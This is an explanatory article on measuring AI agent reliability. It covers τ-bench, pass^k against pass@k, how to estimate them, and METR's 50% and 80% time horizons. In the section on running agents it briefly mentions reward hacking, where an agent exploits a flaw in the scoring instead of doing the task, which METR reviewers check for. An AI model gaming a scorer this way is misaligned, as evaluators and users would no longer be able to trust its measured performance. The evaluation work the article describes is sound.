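# Consistency Metrics and High-Reliability Time Horizons Compared with Average Success in AI Agents

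## How AI agents are tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Suppose an airline uses one to answer its customers. On Monday, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to fly to a different city. The airline's rules forbid changes to such tickets, so the agent offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. The customer agrees, and the agent books the new flight with one free checked bag, which the customer's membership level includes. On Tuesday, a second customer with the same kind of ticket and membership makes the same request. The agent cancels and rebooks as before, but charges for the bag. Both customers get a message that the booking is complete, but only the first booking is correct, because the second customer's bag should also have been free.

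That story is fiction, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on similar requests. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its retail part has 115 tasks. The agent gets a document of company rules and tools for reading and changing the database. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if the agent enters a payment method that the customer does not have on file. Other rules exist only in the document. The baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, so it would not block a mistake like Tuesday's.

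### Tasks, runs, harnesses and graders

A task is a single problem with a fixed starting point and a fixed test of success. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task by four things: a description in ordinary language, a starting state (here, the contents of the airline's database), the available tools, and a rule that checks the starting and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Each run begins with the database back in its starting state and the agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it cannot learn from them.

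A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it a list of tools, carries out the tool calls it writes, feeds back the results and ends the loop. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers. The same model may score differently with a different harness. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a harness for each new model before starting the main set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

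An automatic grader is a program that decides whether a run succeeded, and it can check the outcome instead of relying on the agent's claim. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues grade in two parts. One part compares the whole database after the conversation with the single correct final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. The other searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a sum of money. Each part gives 1 or 0 and the score is their product, so a run that fails either part scores 0.

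This scheme works only if each task has one correct outcome. If the script for a simulated customer doesn't specify a payment method, the customer might name a credit card on one run and a gift card on the next, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistake. So Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the scripts until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low or zero success rate.

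Graders still err in both directions. In τ-bench, an agent can break the rules by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, yet score full marks because the database ends up right. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in the successor test, τ²-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Some tasks are also broken. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many runs, the task is more likely to be at fault than the model. A few such faults have little effect on an average but distort measures that require near-perfect success, which is one reason METR gives for not reporting results at a 99% success level.

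### Why two runs of the same agent differ

In τ-bench, the customer's script, the rules and the starting database are the same on every run, and the tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same data gives the same answer. Runs vary because language models generate the conversation. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The customer is also a language model, working from a script of the customer's identity and goals, so both sides of the conversation vary. The customer might mention the bag in the first message on one run, but only after the agent has quoted a price on another.

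Runs may differ even when the software always takes the most likely word instead of drawing one at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions floating-point non-determinism among the known causes of inconsistency. Computers round the numbers they work with, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two words are almost equally likely, that can be enough to change which one the software picks.

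A changed word is usually harmless, and many different conversations end with the same correct booking. But an agent builds on its own earlier steps. If it never looks up the customer's membership level, every later step proceeds without that information, and the agent records the bag as a paid one. In real service, customers also phrase things in their own ways and computer systems time out, variation that τ-bench excludes. Gupta therefore asks what percentage of bookings would succeed if a travel-booking agent ran 1,000 times on varied phrasings of the same request, with occasional system failures.

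### What average success leaves out

The usual score is average success, the share of runs that succeed, averaged over all the tasks in a test. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in June 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, averaged about 61% on the retail tasks and about 35% on the airline tasks. Average success is easy to compute and to compare between models, and it estimates how often an agent would succeed on a task picked at random from the test.

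Two agents can both score 60% on a test of 100 tasks but differ in consistency. One might succeed every time on 60 of the tasks and never on the other 40, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. If each task were run twice, the first agent would get both runs right on 60 tasks and the second on about 36. A company could learn which requests the first agent fails and send those to its staff, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which might fail on any request. Rabanser and colleagues object that accuracy scores don't show this difference, and that they count a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each.

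Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated its coding agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Their average, 52%, would be a poor guide to performance on either task.

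### Repeatability and coverage

People call an agent reliable in two senses. The first is repeatability, or how consistently an agent succeeds again at a task it has already done successfully. In *New Paper*, their essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the failure as "right today and wrong tomorrow on the same thing". The second is coverage, or the share of tasks at a given level of difficulty that the agent can do at all. A pocket calculator, for example, has nearly perfect repeatability but covers only arithmetic.

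Average success and consistency can differ, as in METR's results for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. METR's fitted curve gives the agent roughly even odds of success on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run of around a third of these tasks, failed on every run of around another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

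Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding each time it tries a task in that mixed third. Its chance of solving a new task of this length is then also 50% (the third it always solves, plus half of the mixed third). Once it has solved a task, its chance of solving it again is about 83%, because most of the tasks it solves on a first try are tasks it always solves. Under the same assumption, two-thirds of its failures come from tasks it never solves. These figures are rough. METR's standard procedure is to run each task six times, which is too few to distinguish an agent that always succeeds from one that succeeds 95% of the time.

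Two stricter scores are now used alongside average success. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task, so it measures repeatability. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent's predicted success rate is 80%. It mostly measures coverage, because METR estimates it from runs at many different tasks taken together. An agent could reach 80% at some length by solving four-fifths of such tasks every time and the rest never. The horizon also partly reflects repeatability, because agents succeed at some tasks only some of the time. METR says the meaning of a two-hour horizon at 50% success is "somewhere in between" being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance on each.

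Average success has risen quickly from one generation of models to the next, but published findings seem to conflict on whether the strict measures have risen as fast. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define to include consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent can predict its own failures. METR, however, finds very similar trends for horizons at 50% and 80% success. Both findings may well be right, since they concern different quantities. If the strict measures do lag, part of the lag could also come from the arithmetic of the measures or from the curve that METR fits, and that part would be weak evidence about the agents.

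Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an internal system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

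How far people can leave such agents unchecked remains uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues separate tools that assist a person from agents that act alone, and argue that the tools can be less reliable because someone reviews their output. A clerk who reviewed each booking before it took effect might catch Tuesday's error, though the review would take time, and without the clerk the customer pays for the bag. In a note published by METR (2026), one of its time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task to an AI. In that author's view, tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

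## Pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") and τ-bench in the same 2024 paper. They had customer service in mind, where many people make similar requests and expect the same rules to apply to everyone.

### One task in τ-bench

In one of the retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her script, which the agent never sees, covers this case. She prefers whichever option saves her more money, but wants to know the amount for each. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

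In the original version, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis and sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. To succeed, the agent has to find the order, work out the two sums ($54.04 and $41.64), tell her both, and return the bottle with the refund going to her credit card.

The grader runs after the customer ends the conversation. For the run to pass, the return must be the only change to the database, and both sums must appear in the agent's messages. If the agent exchanges the chair before comparing the sums, the rules no longer allow the return, and the run fails. An agent might well make that mistake on one run and avoid it on the next.

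### Definition

Call p the agent's success rate on one task, meaning the share of runs it would get right if it tried that task a very large number of times. If the runs are independent, the chance that k of them all succeed is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over all N tasks in the test:

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

When k = 1, pass^k equals average success. As k grows, small failure rates compound. A task the agent gets right 99% of the time contributes 0.92 to pass^8, a 90% task contributes 0.43, and a 50% task contributes almost nothing.

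According to *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, the multiplication works only if the runs are independent and the task and the whole set-up stay the same in every run. If a company updates its model halfway through the runs, the formula no longer gives the chance that k new runs all succeed.

The two agents from the earlier example both average 60%, this time on ten tasks. Agent A always solves six and never solves the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each. For A, six tasks contribute 1 and four contribute 0 for any k, so pass^8 is 60%. For B, every task contributes 0.6^8, so pass^8 is 1.7%.

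These are the two extremes. For an agent with average success a, pass^k is always between a^k and a. The upper limit holds because, if p is the success rate on a single task, p^k is never larger than p. The two are equal only when p is 0 or 1, as with agent A. The lower limit holds because, for the same average success, uneven rates across tasks raise the average of p^k. With two tasks at 40% and 80%, pass^2 is the average of 0.16 and 0.64, which is 0.40. With both tasks at 60%, it is 0.36.

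### Pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once

Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, an older measure of the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. On a single task, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure from Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 70.2% of them at least once.

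For agents A and B, the two measures give the following scores.

| Runs (k) | A: pass^k | A: pass@k | B: pass^k | B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

B looks nearly perfect on one measure and nearly useless on the other. Which measure is fairer depends on whether there is a way to identify a successful run. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best attempt. A further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among its 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they did without the oracle and took the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability.

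In customer service there's usually no such oracle, and the attempts themselves have effects. An agent that rebooked a passenger eight times, hoping one booking would be right, would leave incorrect bookings in the airline's database. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. The essay gives the example of a 20-sided die with one winning face, which succeeds on 5% of rolls but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker still accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person waiting on the result. Anthropic similarly advises developers to use pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same good result every time.

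The choice of metric also affects how developers tune a model. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts make it more likely that at least one works. That variety seems unlikely to help an agent that has to get every run right.

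Real agents fall between A and B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, which involved fixing reported bugs in real software. They treat pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. An agent built on Devstral-2 had an average success rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

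### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly. Testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues then calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the score for the test is the average of this over all tasks.

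Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from the eight and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so the estimate of pass^k is 15/70, or 0.214. A shortcut, raising the observed success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power, gives 0.316 instead. A popular explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, presents this shortcut as the formula for pass^k.

The shortcut overstates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and testers run the task twice. The shortcut gives 1 if both runs succeed (a 25% chance), 0.25 if only one does (50%), and 0 if neither does (25%), which averages to 0.375. The group-counting estimate gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to exactly 0.25.

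The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Raising a number to a power stretches high values more than low ones, so a lucky set of runs adds more to the estimate than an equally unlucky set takes away. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this holds in general. Counting the share of groups of k runs that are all successes avoids the bias, because each group has a p^k chance of being all successes and the share therefore averages p^k, however many runs the testers did. The same paper proves that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives scores that are too low on average.

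The shortcut's 0.316 would be the correct pass^4 if the agent's true success rate were 75%, but six successes in eight don't establish that. The true rate could easily be 60% or 90%. If testers ran many tasks with a true rate of 75%, eight times each, some would have eight successes and others four, and the shortcut's estimates would average about 0.39, which is higher than the true 0.316. The unbiased estimate can be crude for any one task (three successes in eight give exactly zero for k = 4), but its errors average out over a large test.

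Another shortcut, raising the average success rate to the power k, errs in the opposite direction. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so has about a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row. That calculation is right for a single task, or for tasks that are all equally hard. Applied to the average of a test with tasks of mixed difficulty, it gives the lowest pass^k possible for that average. For agent A, it would give a pass^8 of 1.7%, when the correct figure is 60%.

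The unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k runs of every task, so six runs per task aren't enough to estimate pass^8. With exactly k runs per task, the estimate is the share of tasks the agent completed every time.

### GPT-4o's result in 2024

Pass^k became well known through GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks, where its average success was about 61% but its pass^8 was under 25%. Yao and colleagues concluded that even the best agents of the time were "quite inconsistent".

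That is a big drop, but if GPT-4o had resembled agent B, with a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. An agent with a pass^8 near 25% must solve many tasks almost every time, because even a task it solves on 80% of runs has only a 17% chance of being solved on all eight. For example, an agent would match both figures if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the rest. GPT-4o's real success rates were no doubt spread more smoothly.

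Sierra's *tau-bench*, the description that accompanies the test's code, gives more detailed scores for GPT-4o on the retail tasks. (Sierra, where Yao and colleagues did the work, makes customer-service agents.) Pass^k was 60.4% for one run, 49.1% for two, 43.0% for three and 38.3% for four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, with a 60.4% chance of success on each run, pass^k for four runs would have been 13.3%.

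Dividing each score by the one before gives the chance that the agent succeeds again on the same task after succeeding every time so far. For GPT-4o, this chance was 81% after one success, 88% after two, and 89% after three. Agent B would stay at 60%. GPT-4o's chance rose because a task it had already solved several times was probably one it nearly always solved.

The same scores show how often two runs of one task had different results. The first run succeeded and the second failed 11.3% of the time (60.4% minus 49.1%), and the reverse order is equally likely, so the results differed in about 23% of pairs. For an agent with the same average success rate on equally hard tasks, they would differ in about 48% of pairs, and for agent A they would never differ. GPT-4o was thus inconsistent on a sizeable part of the test, but many of its failures came from tasks that it seldom or never solved.

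### What else moves the score

Pass^k depends on both ability and repeatability. An agent that fails every task on every run is perfectly repeatable but scores zero, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency, which counts repeated failure as consistent. Middling scores are also ambiguous, since Agent A has a pass^8 of 60%, but so does an agent that succeeds about 94% of the time on every task. A pass^k score is therefore hard to interpret without average success, which is 60% for Agent A and about 94% for the other agent. *Bank-World* gives more detail by reporting how many of its 25 tasks each agent solved in none, some or all of eight runs.

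The score also depends on k, and there is no natural choice of k. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task. The second agent leads at k = 3, 51% to 50%, but trails at k = 4, 41% to 50%. A larger k can also widen a lead considerably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, a gap of nine points. On pass^20, Opus 5 led by 30 points, 47.5% to 17.6%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

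Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of the same task. It doesn't measure the chance of serving eight customers without a mistake, because customers usually bring different requests. If each customer brought one of the ten tasks at random, agents A and B would both have only a 1.7% chance of serving all eight correctly, although A would still have the advantage that its failures are predictable.

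The simulated customer causes some failures by contradicting its own goal or otherwise making the task impossible, but these runs still count against the agent. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people check each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. They found customer errors serious enough to block the task in 6 of 50 retail conversations (12%) and 13 of 100 airline ones (13%). If such errors occurred at random in 12% of runs, an otherwise flawless agent would average 88%, but its pass^8 would be only 36%. Its pass^8 would be higher if the errors were concentrated in the same few tasks. It's unclear how well these rates apply to the 2024 results, for which an older model played the customer. Even so, customer errors could explain a good part of the gap between GPT-4o's average and its pass^8.

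Broken tasks lower the score too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of test results, lists known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the faults include answer keys that require the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it, ambiguous descriptions, and requests involving past dates. An encyclopedia article on τ-bench says the benchmark's maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026 and now mark the original release as outdated.

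These faults don't all affect pass^k in the same way. If a task's answer key is wrong, a rule-following agent fails the task on every run, which lowers its score on a 50-task test by two points on both average success and pass^8. An ambiguous task lowers pass^8 more than average success. If the simulated customer's choice of payment method matches the answer key only half the time, a perfect agent passes half its runs of that task. This lowers average success by one point but pass^8 by almost two, and the agent looks unreliable even though only the customer's answers varied.

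## The 50% and 80% time horizons

While pass^k depends on repeating the same task, a time horizon depends on how well an agent performs as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure to compare models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the agents of 2025 on one scale. Most tests can't do this because their tasks are similar in difficulty, so early models fail nearly all of them and later models pass nearly all.

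### Timing people on the tasks

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's original suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 66 are single-step questions that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours. The other five are eight-hour machine learning research problems. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

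To find out how long each task takes, METR pays skilled people to attempt it, with bonuses for success and speed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. David Rein of METR explains in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that the geometric mean keeps a few very slow people from dominating the result.

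Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in only 286. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. They acknowledge that this makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

Many task lengths are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on expert judgement instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, as METR timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

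METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people who already have the relevant expertise, which is unusual. Many AI tests use questions that few people can answer, but a model that solves olympiad mathematics may still fail at an ordinary chore. Rein hopes that human time more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a newer suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the newer suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

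### Running the agents and fitting a curve

In its six runs per task, METR limits time and how much text the model may process. If a task gives partial credit, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

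The next step is to fit a curve for each agent that predicts its success rate from the length of the task:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

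METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

This way of fitting gives surprising failures a lot of influence. Each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to it. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.69, while a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. As METR explains, a few failures on very easy tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon.

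### The horizon ratio

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. To find it, divide the chance of success by the chance of failure to get the odds. In METR's formula the odds are (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. So at the 80% horizon

(h/t)^β = 4, which gives t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Dividing the 50% horizon by this length gives the horizon ratio:

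50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

The ratio of the two horizons depends only on the slope of the curve, because the 50% horizon cancels out. The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

| Slope (β) | Horizon ratio | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 21 minutes |
| 1 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 60 minutes |

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5. The curve's slope is therefore log 4 / log 5.5, or about 0.8, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, GPT-5's success rate is about 98% on one-minute tasks, 86% at 15 minutes, 66% at one hour and 26% at eight hours.

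GPT-5's ratio was typical of its time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Slopes are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, which would make GPT-5's slope about 0.56 without changing the curve or either horizon.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results at every task length affect the 80% horizon, not just results on tasks the agent nearly always solves. If an agent improved only on very long tasks, the fitted curve could become shallower and its 80% horizon could fall, even though the agent had become no worse at any task.

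### What a horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

Time horizons are based on how long a task takes a person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems in some of METR's own software. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore struggle with work that takes an experienced employee far less than two hours.

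Horizons also depend on the tasks in the suite. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from about 2.3 to 3.6 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to eight hours for the new estimate. Kwa and colleagues add that few of their original tasks punish a single mistake, and that the suite includes little work requiring very high reliability. An 80% horizon measured on these tasks may overestimate the horizon for work where one mistake does lasting damage.

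In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, the 80% is an average over all tasks as long as the agent's 80% horizon, so it is also a misreading that the agent succeeds on 80% of its runs at each of those tasks.

### The same horizon with different consistency

Suppose agents C and D both have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, which makes their 80% horizon 30 minutes. At each task length, C always solves certain tasks and never solves the others, while D has the same chance of success on every task. Their average success is equal at every length, so METR's method would give them the same curve, apart from chance variation, even though their pass^8 is very different.

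| Task length | Average success, both agents | C: pass^8 | D: pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 20% | under 0.001% |

If a company required a pass^8 of 80%, agent C would meet the standard on 30-minute tasks, but agent D would meet it only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less.

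GPT-5 was between these extremes on tasks near its 50% horizon. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third, its pass^8 across the whole group would be about 34%, almost all of it from the tasks it always solved.

The 34% may be too high. If the agent's true success rate was 95% on the tasks it solved in all of METR's few runs, its pass^8 for the group would be about 22%. The breakdown also covers only tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, and the mix may differ near its 80% horizon. METR publishes its raw data, so anyone could calculate pass^k for other task lengths, with k up to the number of runs per task.

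### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

Under this formula, the horizon for any success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, the 99% horizon would be about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The existing suite has few useful tasks of that length. Its single-step questions take people up to 30 seconds, while the HCAST tasks start at about a minute. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the two groups. A 99% horizon for GPT-5 would therefore depend largely on questions like the one about the shell script, which an agent can answer without tools.

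Short tasks are also hard to time. In a small sample of recordings, people working on 5-to-15-minute tasks often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a 30-second task, reading could take most of the time.

Measuring high success rates requires a lot of data too. On 300 tasks tried once each, an agent with a 99% success rate would fail about three and an agent with a 98% rate about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running the same 300 tasks again would help only partly, because they might not include the kinds of tasks the agent fails.

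Broken tasks are another problem. Suppose a scoring fault makes 2% of tasks at every length impossible to pass. If METR read the horizons directly from the lowered success rates, GPT-5's 50% horizon would fall by about 5% and its 80% horizon by about 12%. No agent would have a 99% horizon, because even a perfect agent would pass only 98% of tasks.

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. Their similar growth is only weak evidence about rare failures. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and if its slope stays constant, the horizons it gives for every success rate grow equally fast. An agent that fails 2% of the time on even the easiest tasks could keep doing so while its 50% and 80% horizons doubled.

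## What it means for reliability to lag average success

The claim that reliability lags average success can mean four things. The strict score (pass^k or the 80% horizon) may be lower than the ordinary one (average success or the 50% horizon). The gap between them may be widening. The strict score may be growing more slowly. Or it may reach a given level later than the ordinary score does. These meanings are easy to confuse. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, write both that reliability gains "lag behind" accuracy improvements and that there is a "widening gap", but one could be true without the other.

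### Lower, wider, slower, later

A strict reliability score can't be higher than the ordinary score. An agent can't pass all eight runs of a task more often than it passes a single run. Similarly, because success falls as tasks get longer, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A strict score that is lower than the ordinary one is therefore no evidence about how agents are changing.

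If average success and reliability both keep rising, the lower score always reaches a given level after the higher one, so knowing that reliability gets there later adds little to knowing that it is lower. The length of the delay matters, and so does whether it is growing.

The other two claims depend on the numbers. In these invented examples, the pass^8 figures assume that every task has the same success rate.

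| Ordinary score | Strict score | Gap | Which grows faster, in percentage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon: 2 to 4 hours | 80% horizon: 30 to 60 minutes | Widens from 1.5 to 3 hours | Neither |
| 50% horizon: 2 to 8 hours | 80% horizon: 30 to 60 minutes | Widens from 1.5 to 7 hours | Ordinary |
| Average success: 60% to 80% | pass^8: 2% to 17% | Widens from 58 to 63 points | Strict |
| Average success: 80% to 95% | pass^8: 17% to 66% | Narrows from 63 to 29 points | Strict |

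The gap widens in three of the four cases, but the strict score grows more slowly in only one. In the last case, the gap narrows and the strict score grows faster but still reaches any given level later than the ordinary score. The claims aren't completely independent, because the gap must widen if the ordinary score is rising and the strict score grows by a smaller percentage.

Comparisons of school pass rates have the same problem when gaps are measured in percentage points. Education Week (2008) compared seventh-grade mathematics in the Bronx, in New York City, with the suburbs of Westchester. In one year the pass rate rose from 43% to 58% in the Bronx and from 73% to 83% in Westchester, so the gap fell from 30 points to 25. But the gap in average test scores grew, and the gap in pass rates hardly changed when measured by the logarithm of the odds of passing.

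Growth rates depend on the scale too. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that METR's 50% horizon doubles with roughly every six-percentage-point rise in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. A steady rise in average success and exponential growth in the horizon can therefore describe the same progress. Comparing points gained on one measure with doublings on another would show a difference even if reliability had not changed.

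Time horizons can grow faster even under a demanding standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with human-level reliability, judged against the people METR timed. That horizon has risen much more steeply than the 50% one.

### How long the 80% horizon trails

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months, and the horizon ratio (the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon) stays fixed at R. The 80% horizon is then always the 50% horizon divided by R, so it also doubles every D months. By the time it reaches eight hours, the 50% horizon must have reached R times eight hours. That takes log₂ R further doublings, so

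delay = D × log₂ R

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 equals 2.46 doublings, so the delay is 3.6 × 2.46, or about nine months. If the 50% horizon reached eight hours in January, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around October. Doubling the ratio to 11 would add another 3.6 months, making the delay about 12 and a half months.

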